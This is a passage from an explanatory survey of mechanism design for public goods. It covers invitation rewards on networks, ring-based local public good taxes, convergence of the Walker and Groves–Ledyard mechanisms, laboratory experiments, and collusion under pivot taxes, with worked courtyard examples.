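- Agent b values the item at 7 but owes 10, so it passes the item on. Agents a, b and c receive 2.5, 4 and 2, and the owner keeps 1.5.
- The next agent on the chain owes 17. Of this, 10 repays b, and the remaining 7 goes to this agent and two others whom b introduced.
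- The third agent also owes 17, which repays the second. It values the item at 18 and keeps it.

Someone further along the chain values the item at 19 but does not get it. If the owner had used Cavallo's rule among only a, b and c, the item would have gone to b, who values it at 7.

Zhang and colleagues proved that reporting one's true value and inviting all one's neighbours is a dominant strategy, that no honest participant loses, and that the owner never runs a deficit. The item always goes to someone who values it at least as much as any of the owner's neighbours does.

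They also state that the leftover money tends to zero as the number of agents grows, but this needs a further condition. At each step, the owner keeps the gap between the second- and third-highest branch values, multiplied by the share of agents in the two highest-valued branches. If there are only two branches, the owner keeps the whole payment however many agents join. Suppose the owner of a car knows only agents 2 and 3, who value it at 8 and 5. These two agents can invite agents 1 and 4, who value it at 10 and 4. Agent 2 wins and pays 5, and nobody receives a refund.

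Zhang and colleagues concluded that no truthful, voluntary rule that avoids a deficit can guarantee any fixed share of the highest value on all networks. Suppose the owner knows only one person, who values the item at 8 and has a friend who values it at 10. The first person can get the item free by not mentioning the friend, so they would need at least 8 to make the introduction, and the friend would have to provide that money. The two are in the same position as Myerson and Satterthwaite's seller and buyer.

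### A ring for each local public good

In a network with many public goods, each good may affect only some of the people. For example, a mobile phone mast's signal to a distant phone interferes with nearby phones, but its weaker signal to a nearby phone does not reach distant ones. Sharma and Teneketzis (2012) give this example in *Local public good provisioning in networks*, where they design taxes for such networks. The taxes sum to zero in Nash equilibrium.

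Taxes that use only neighbours' reports start from Hurwicz's two-number scheme. A single ring for the whole group fails if only some of the agents pay for a good. Suppose five agents form a ring but a lamp affects only agents 1, 2 and 3, so only they pay for it. Under Hurwicz's formula, their prices are a_2 − a_3, a_3 − a_4 and a_4 − a_5, which add up to a_2 − a_5 instead of zero.

Sharma and Teneketzis therefore put the users of each good in a separate ring and run Hurwicz's scheme once for each ring. A user sends a proposed level and a price number for every good that affects it. The price numbers of the next two users in a good's ring set the user's price for that good, and the fines for disagreeing about the level stay within that ring. A user's total tax is the sum of its taxes for all the goods that affect it.

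Suppose one lamp affects neighbours 1, 2 and 3, whose favourite levels are 6, 3 and 0 hours. A second lamp affects neighbours 3, 4 and 5, whose favourite levels are 1, 2 and 6 hours. In equilibrium, each lamp stays on for three hours.

| Neighbour | Tax for lamp 1 | Tax for lamp 2 | Total tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | – | 9 |
| 2 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 3 | −9 | −6 | −15 |
| 4 | – | −3 | −3 |
| 5 | – | 9 | 9 |
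| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The budget also balances away from equilibrium. If the users of the first lamp propose their favourite levels instead of agreeing on three hours, and send price numbers of 1, 4 and 1, their taxes are −18, 0 and 18. These sum to zero, even though neighbour 3 pays for light it doesn't want.

Each good needs at least three users. With two, the second-next user in the ring is the user itself, who could then change its own price.

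Sharma and Teneketzis proved that every equilibrium is efficient when the valuations are concave, that at least one equilibrium exists, and that no user ends up worse off than with no goods and no taxes. A user sends two numbers for each good that affects it, however large the network is. In the example, neighbour 3 sends four numbers and the others send two each.

Although each tax depends on only a few messages, the scheme needs a network operator who receives every message. Users don't see the messages that determine taxes elsewhere in the network, so they could not tell if someone there paid too little. The operator also moves money between users who may not know each other. Sharma and Teneketzis assume that the operator knows the whole network and has no interest in the outcome.

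### Messages that stand in for distant agents

Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2018), in *Distributed Mechanism Design with Learning Guarantees*, considered a setting where one decision affects everybody, but each agent's level and tax may depend only on its own message and those of its immediate neighbours. The messages therefore have to carry information about distant agents.

Agent i sends a number y_i, its contribution to the level of the public good, and a copy of every agent's number, including its own. It takes its neighbours' numbers from them directly, and each distant agent's number from the neighbour on the shortest path to that agent. It pays a fine equal to the squared difference between each copy and its source, so in equilibrium all the copies are accurate. Agent i's level is the average of all n numbers as it learns them. Its price per unit is

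p_i = δ(n − 1) · (y_i as copied by a neighbour − average of the others' numbers),

where δ is a positive constant. Agent i cannot change its own price, because both parts come from its neighbours' messages. In the full scheme, each copy is also a fixed fraction ξ of its source, slightly below 1, and the formulas undo this scaling. Sinha and Anastasopoulos added the factor to make repeated adjustment converge.

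Suppose the three courtyard neighbours are linked in a line, so that agents 1 and 3 can communicate only through agent 2. With δ = 1, the equilibrium numbers are 4, 3 and 2, which average three hours. The prices are 3, 0 and −3, the same Lindahl prices as under Walker's scheme, and the taxes are 9, 0 and −9.

This budget balances only in equilibrium. Suppose agent 2 mistakenly passes on 2.5 instead of 2 as agent 3's number. Agent 1's formula then gives 3.17 hours of light, while the other two formulas still give 3, so the group doesn't agree on the level. The error also raises agent 3's price from −3 to −2 and lowers agent 1's from 3 to 2.5. With ξ = 0.9, the payments add up to a surplus of about 2.4.

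Sinha and Anastasopoulos leave balance at every message profile to future work. One difficulty arises in a line network, where agent 2's fine depends on the messages of agents 2 and 3, so agent 1 is the natural recipient. But agent 1 has no link to agent 3 and cannot see whether agent 2's copy is wrong.

### What each scheme needs from a central authority

| Scheme | When honest or equilibrium play holds | Balance | Central authority |
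|---|---|---|---|
| M-DPOP (Petcu and colleagues) | Honesty is best if the others follow the algorithm | Surplus | Bank that collects taxes |
| Partial refunds (Petcu) | Same | Smaller surplus, no deficit | Bank and a trusted party to arrange the tree |
| BB-M-DPOP (Petcu) | Not always, as the chain shows | Exact at every profile | Bank and a trusted party to arrange the tree |
| Rewards for invitations (Zhang and colleagues) | Honesty and inviting are dominant | Surplus, no deficit | Owner who receives all reports |
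| A ring for each good (Sharma and Teneketzis) | Nash equilibrium | Exact at every profile | Operator who receives all messages |
| Copied messages (Sinha and Anastasopoulos) | Nash equilibrium | Exact in equilibrium only | Nobody who sees all messages |

Even the last scheme needs some help from outside the network. In the line of three, agent 1 pays 9 and agent 3 receives 9, but they have no link, so someone has to transfer the money from one to the other. If the payments don't balance while the agents are still adjusting their messages, someone must also cover the shortfall or hold the surplus. The designer has to know the network and set limits on how sharply the agents' valuations curve, because the choice of δ and ξ depends on both.

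## Adjustment, experiments and collusion

Taxes that balance in Nash equilibrium work as intended only if people reach the equilibrium. The proofs for all the schemes also cover only cases where a single agent changes its message. In practice a group may start far from equilibrium, and some members may make private deals.

### Best replies in the courtyard

Suppose the three neighbours decide afresh every evening, and each sends the message that would have been best against the other two messages of the evening before. Under Walker's ring, agent i's best reply is

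m_i = θ_i − 2m_{i+1}.

If the next neighbour raises its message by 1, the lights stay on an hour longer and agent i's price rises by 1. Agent i lowers its message by 1 for each of these reasons. Under the Groves–Ledyard tax, the best reply is

m_i = (3θ_i − (3 − γ)s)/(3 + 2γ),

where s is the sum of the other two messages. The table shows the hours of light if each neighbour starts by sending 1.1, which gives 3.3 hours instead of the efficient three.

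| Evening | Walker | Groves–Ledyard, γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 3 | γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.63 | 2.76 | 3 | 3.29 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 3.47 | 3.19 | 3 | 3.27 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 2.41 | 2.85 | 3 | 3.26 |
| 4 | 7.8 | 3.73 | 3.12 | 3 | 3.25 |

Under Walker's ring the error doubles and changes sign every evening, because all three neighbours correct the same error and each assumes the others will keep their messages unchanged. By the fourth evening the messages are −30.4, 20.6 and 17.6, and agent 2 owes 374 for 7.8 hours of light. The taxes still sum to zero. Healy (2005) shows in *Learning Dynamics for Mechanism Design* that with quadratic valuations such an error grows by a factor of n − 1 per round, regardless of how sharply the valuations curve.

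Even if each neighbour moves only a tenth of the way to its best reply, the level settles at three hours, but the differences between the messages, which set the prices, still grow by about 1.5 per cent an evening.

The Groves–Ledyard penalty dampens the overcorrection. In the courtyard the messages settle if γ is above 0.75, but at γ = 100 the error shrinks by only 4 per cent an evening. With n neighbours, γ must exceed n(n − 2)/(2(n − 1)), or about half the size of the group. According to Healy and Mathevet, Muench and Walker showed in 1983 that in a large economy the tax is highly unstable if γ stays small and gives people almost no reason to move towards equilibrium if γ grows.

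### Schemes designed to settle

A game is supermodular if a higher message from one player never makes the others less inclined to raise theirs. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts proved in 1990 that if messages in such a game have upper and lower limits, players who learn in almost any sensible way end up between the lowest and the highest Nash equilibrium. If there is only one equilibrium, they reach it. In the courtyard, the Groves–Ledyard tax is supermodular when γ is at least 3.

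Walker's ring is never supermodular, so later designers added a second number to the message. In a scheme that Kim published in 1993, each agent sends a request m_i and a forecast f_i of the level, and the level is again the sum of the requests. Agent i's price per unit is

c/n − Σ_{j≠i} m_j + (1/n) Σ_{j≠i} f_j,

and it also pays a fine of (f_i − y)²/2 for a wrong forecast. In the courtyard equilibrium everybody forecasts three hours, the requests are 4, 1 and −2, and the prices are the Lindahl prices of 3, 0 and −3.

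Kim proved that this scheme converges if people adjust gradually in whatever direction raises their payoff. It may not converge if they jump to their best replies. In the courtyard, best replies make the swings in the level grow by about 15 per cent an evening. Van Essen, Lazzati and Walker (2012), in *Out-of-equilibrium performance of three Lindahl mechanisms*, work through a case where valuations curve twice as sharply and the swings die out.

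Chen (2002) generalised Kim's scheme by multiplying the requests and forecasts in the price by a factor γ and by fining each agent for the others' wrong forecasts too, with a weight δ. The result is supermodular for suitable values of the two. In the courtyard these are the values that satisfy

2δ + 2 ≤ γ ≤ 3δ,

and the smallest are δ = 2 and γ = 6.

The drawback of this stability is that neither scheme balances until the forecasts are right. Suppose all three neighbours forecast three hours and the lights stay on for four. Kim's taxes then fall short by 6.5. Chen's, with δ = 2 and γ = 6, fall short by 40.5, three times the lights' maximum possible value to the group.

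Healy and Mathevet argue that best replies should be a contraction, meaning that whenever messages change, the best replies to them change by less. They prefer this to supermodularity, which doesn't guarantee convergence if messages have no limits and may come with unwanted equilibria at the edges if they do. *The Walker-Groves-Ledyard Mechanism* gives a simple check for contraction in schemes with one number per agent. The amounts by which an agent's best reply moves, in either direction, when each other message rises by one unit must add up to less than 1.

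Healy and Mathevet constructed a scheme in which each agent reports two numbers. It passes the contraction test, leads to Lindahl prices and balances the budget at every message profile, but it needs quasi-linear utility and known limits on how sharply valuations curve. The restriction to quasi-linear utility is hard to avoid, because Kim had shown in 1987 that every scheme for Lindahl allocations is unstable for some preferences if the range of possible preferences is wide enough.

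### The Groves–Ledyard tax in the laboratory

Chen and Plott (1996), in *The Groves-Ledyard mechanism*, tested the tax as Groves and Ledyard wrote it. Earlier experiments had mostly used simplified versions that balanced only in equilibrium, or had required unanimous agreement. In each of four experiments, five undergraduates at the California Institute of Technology played 25 paid rounds with γ = 1 and 25 with γ = 100. Half of the groups started with γ = 1. The efficient level was five units, and one participant in each group lost money on every unit.

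| | γ = 1 | γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the possible gains | 91.1% | 97.7% |
| Rounds with exactly the efficient level | 28% | 47% |
| Messages equal to the equilibrium message | 38% | 80% |
| Messages that were best replies to the last round | 40% | 80% |
| Messages that were best replies to the average of all past rounds | 52% | 81% |

The gains were high even at γ = 1 because the penalties are transfers between participants and cancel out for the group. At γ = 1 a wrong message also reduced the sender's payoff only a little. The participant who disliked the good should have sent −1, but within a range of likely totals −2 paid the same after rounding. Participants in this role chose −2 slightly more often than −1. At γ = 100 the equilibrium message was 1 for all five people, which may have made it easier to find.

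In *Learning and Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Public Goods Provision*, Chen and Tang (1998) added Walker's ring to the comparison and ran seven groups for 100 rounds under each rule. The Groves–Ledyard tax with γ = 100 came closest to the efficient level and settled fastest, followed by the same tax with γ = 1 and then Walker's ring. They suggest that stability depends on how a scheme responds to mistakes. Under the Groves–Ledyard tax, people respond to the average of the others' messages, so one person's error matters less in a larger group.

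Healy compared five rules, with four groups of five people playing 50 rounds under each. The participants knew only their own valuations. Messages under the Groves–Ledyard tax with γ = 100 again settled near equilibrium, but those under Walker's ring did not. In 38 of the 50 rounds, the groups using Walker's ring did not do significantly better than they would have with no public good, and in four rounds they did significantly worse. In the model that best described the participants, each person makes a best reply to the average of the last five rounds.

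### Three Lindahl schemes compared

Van Essen and colleagues tested Walker's ring against Kim's and Chen's schemes. Nine groups of three played 40 rounds under each scheme, and a group could gain up to 243 per round from the public good. The table shows averages over the last 20 rounds.

| | Walker | Kim | Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the possible gain from the good | 26% | 77% | 78% |
| Size of the surplus or deficit | 0 | 48 | 971 |
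| Distance of a person's tax from the Lindahl tax | 97 | 30 | 408 |
| People worse off than with no public good | about 30% | about 5% | about 40% |

Requests under Chen's scheme came closest to their equilibrium values, but the parameters that produced this result also made the taxes larger whenever a forecast was wrong. When Van Essen and colleagues repeated the test with the smallest parameters that keep the scheme supermodular, the imbalance was still larger than 243 in 68 per cent of cases.

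They count any surplus or deficit as a cost of using the scheme. Groups using Kim's scheme then kept about 57 per cent of the possible gain. Groups using Walker's ring kept 26 per cent, although their budgets always balanced, and groups using Chen's scheme lost several times more than the good could bring them. Balancing the budget exactly at every profile is therefore not enough if the decision doesn't settle. These groups had only three members, and none of the experiments described here tested Healy and Mathevet's scheme, which is meant to balance the budget and to settle.

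Van Essen and Walker call the experimental record "mixed at best", so they proposed the scheme in which people name prices and quantities. *Are we there yet* (2018) experimentally compares this scheme with the three Lindahl schemes, because its many inefficient equilibria could make it perform worse. Alberti and Mantilla (2025), in *A mechanism requesting prices and quantities may increase the provision of heterogeneous public goods*, apply it to a project that some people value more than others do.

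### How often people report truthfully

Honesty is a dominant strategy under the pivot tax, so people don't need to learn anything about each other. Many still don't report their true values. Healy reviews three experiments.

- Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac gave participants a positive or negative value for a yes-or-no project. Only 10 per cent of the reports were truthful, and 13 of the 20 participants never reported their true value.
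- Kawagoe and Mori let participants choose from a table of payoffs, which raised the share of truthful reports to 47 per cent.
- Cason and colleagues studied pairs. Only half of the pairs were truthful when the project was all or nothing. When the level could vary continuously and one number described each person's tastes, 81 per cent were.

The difference arises because many lies about a yes-or-no project don't hurt the liar. In Tideman and Tullock's first example, the voter who values option A at 40 dollars pays a tax of 30 dollars after any claim above 30, so claiming 400 is no worse for the voter than claiming 40. In the courtyard, by contrast, a report that is three hours too high moves the lights by an hour and leaves the agent 1.5 worse off.

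Healy's version of the pivot tax had a variable level, and each person reported two numbers, one for the slope of the valuation and one for its curvature. Reports were fully truthful 54 per cent of the time overall and 59 per cent in the last ten rounds. In 200 rounds of play, no group had all five members report truthfully in the same round. Misreporting the slope does no harm if a matching misreport of the curvature leaves the level unchanged, and most of the false reports were close to such combinations. The level was therefore nearly efficient, and the pivot tax had the highest efficiency of Healy's five rules.

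This suggests that people look for reports that pay well given what the others have been doing, rather than work out which report is always safe. A rebate rule that relies on dominant-strategy truthfulness would probably face the same problem.

### Agreements between agents

Under the Bailey–Cavallo rebates, no agent can change its own rebate, but two agents can raise each other's. For example, if agents 2 and 3, who value the car at 8 and 5, agree to report 9.90 and 9.80, agent 1 still gets the car and both of their rebates rise.

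| Agent | Value | Utility, all honest | Utility after the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.25 | 2.55 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.25 | 2.45 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 2.48 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2.48 |
| Sum | | 8.5 | 9.95 |

Neither partner has to pay the other, and the false reports cost them nothing as long as agent 1 reports more than 9.90. Agent 1 pays a higher tax, and agent 4 gains without joining.

Under Walker's ring, colluding agents can lower each other's prices. At the equilibrium messages of 0, 3 and 0, agent 1 can raise its message by 1 while agent 2 lowers its own by 1. The lights still stay on for three hours, but agents 1 and 2 each pay 3 less and agent 3 receives 6 less. However, agent 3's best reply is to send −2. The lights then stay on for only one hour, and agents 1 and 2 have a combined utility of 7, less than the 9 they had before the deal.

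Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in 1979 that Groves payments cannot protect against coalitions whose members pay each other. The balance test for two agents explains why. A pair that can share money acts like a single agent, so by Holmström's theorem it reports truthfully only if its joint payment is a Groves payment for the pair. This requires h_i + h_j to equal S plus a term that depends only on the other agents' reports. Since h_i omits agent i's report and h_j omits agent j's, S must not contain any term that depends on both reports, but in the courtyard example it contains θ_iθ_j/3.

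Returning the money can make collusion more tempting. Under the plain pivot tax, agents 1 and 2 jointly do best in the courtyard if agent 2 reports 6 instead of 3, which raises their combined utility from 15.75 to 18. Under the equal split, they do best if both report 9. The lights then stay on for six hours, each receives a refund of 6.75, and their combined utility rises from 19.5 to 27, while agent 3's utility falls from −6 to −27. Agent 2 loses 3 under this plan, so agent 1 has to share its gain with agent 2.

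One reply is that collusion matters less in large groups. Under the plain pivot tax in the courtyard, the most that two neighbours can gain together is

((θ_i − y)² + (θ_j − y)²)/(2(n − 1)).

This is 2.25 for agents 1 and 2, and 0.16 if there are ten neighbours of each type. But a large group doesn't prevent collusion in a vote between two options if people can claim any amount. Suppose two voters would each pay 20 dollars for option B and a third would pay 70 for A. If the first two both claim 100, B wins, and neither pays any tax because the other's claim alone is enough for B to win. Two voters could do the same in a whole country if each claimed more than everyone outside the pair combined.

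Secrecy is a better defence. If one partner breaks the agreement and reports 20, B still wins, but the partner who claimed 100 is now pivotal and pays 50 for an option worth 20, while the other pays nothing. If reports are secret, neither can check what the other did, so each has to trust a partner who loses nothing by being honest. Secrecy doesn't help against people who trust each other, such as a family, or against one person who controls several votes.

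### The objections of 1977

Economists argued about many of these weaknesses soon after Tideman and Tullock popularised the pivot tax as the demand-revealing process. Groves and Ledyard argued in *Some Limitations of Demand Revealing Processes* that the process wastes the surplus, can bankrupt people, may be unstable, can give some people a reason to misreport, and is open to manipulation by coalitions even without income effects.

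Bankruptcy is possible because the payments don't depend on wealth. If the three residents value the footbridge at 6, 6 and 1, they build it, and the third resident owes a cost share of 3 even if that person has only 2. The constitutional limits that Tideman and Tullock had in mind could guard against this. In their reply to Groves and Ledyard, they added another weakness, that people have too little motivation to work out and report their preferences accurately. They considered this more serious than the other five, but pointed out that every method of collective choice has the same problem. They thought none of the objections made the process unacceptable.

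Joseph Greenberg, Robert Mackay and Tideman criticized Groves and Ledyard's own tax in turn. It has no dominant strategy, and it needs an adjustment process that is stable and that nobody can manipulate. They expected the tax to be even less efficient than the demand-revealing process. Groves and Ledyard answered that nobody had shown the demand-revealing process to be superior and that more theory and evidence were needed.

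In Healy's experiment, the pivot tax performed better than the Groves–Ledyard tax. However, with the valuations used, the pivot tax would have wasted less than 1 per cent of the total value if everyone had been honest. Healy warns that the ranking might differ with other valuations.
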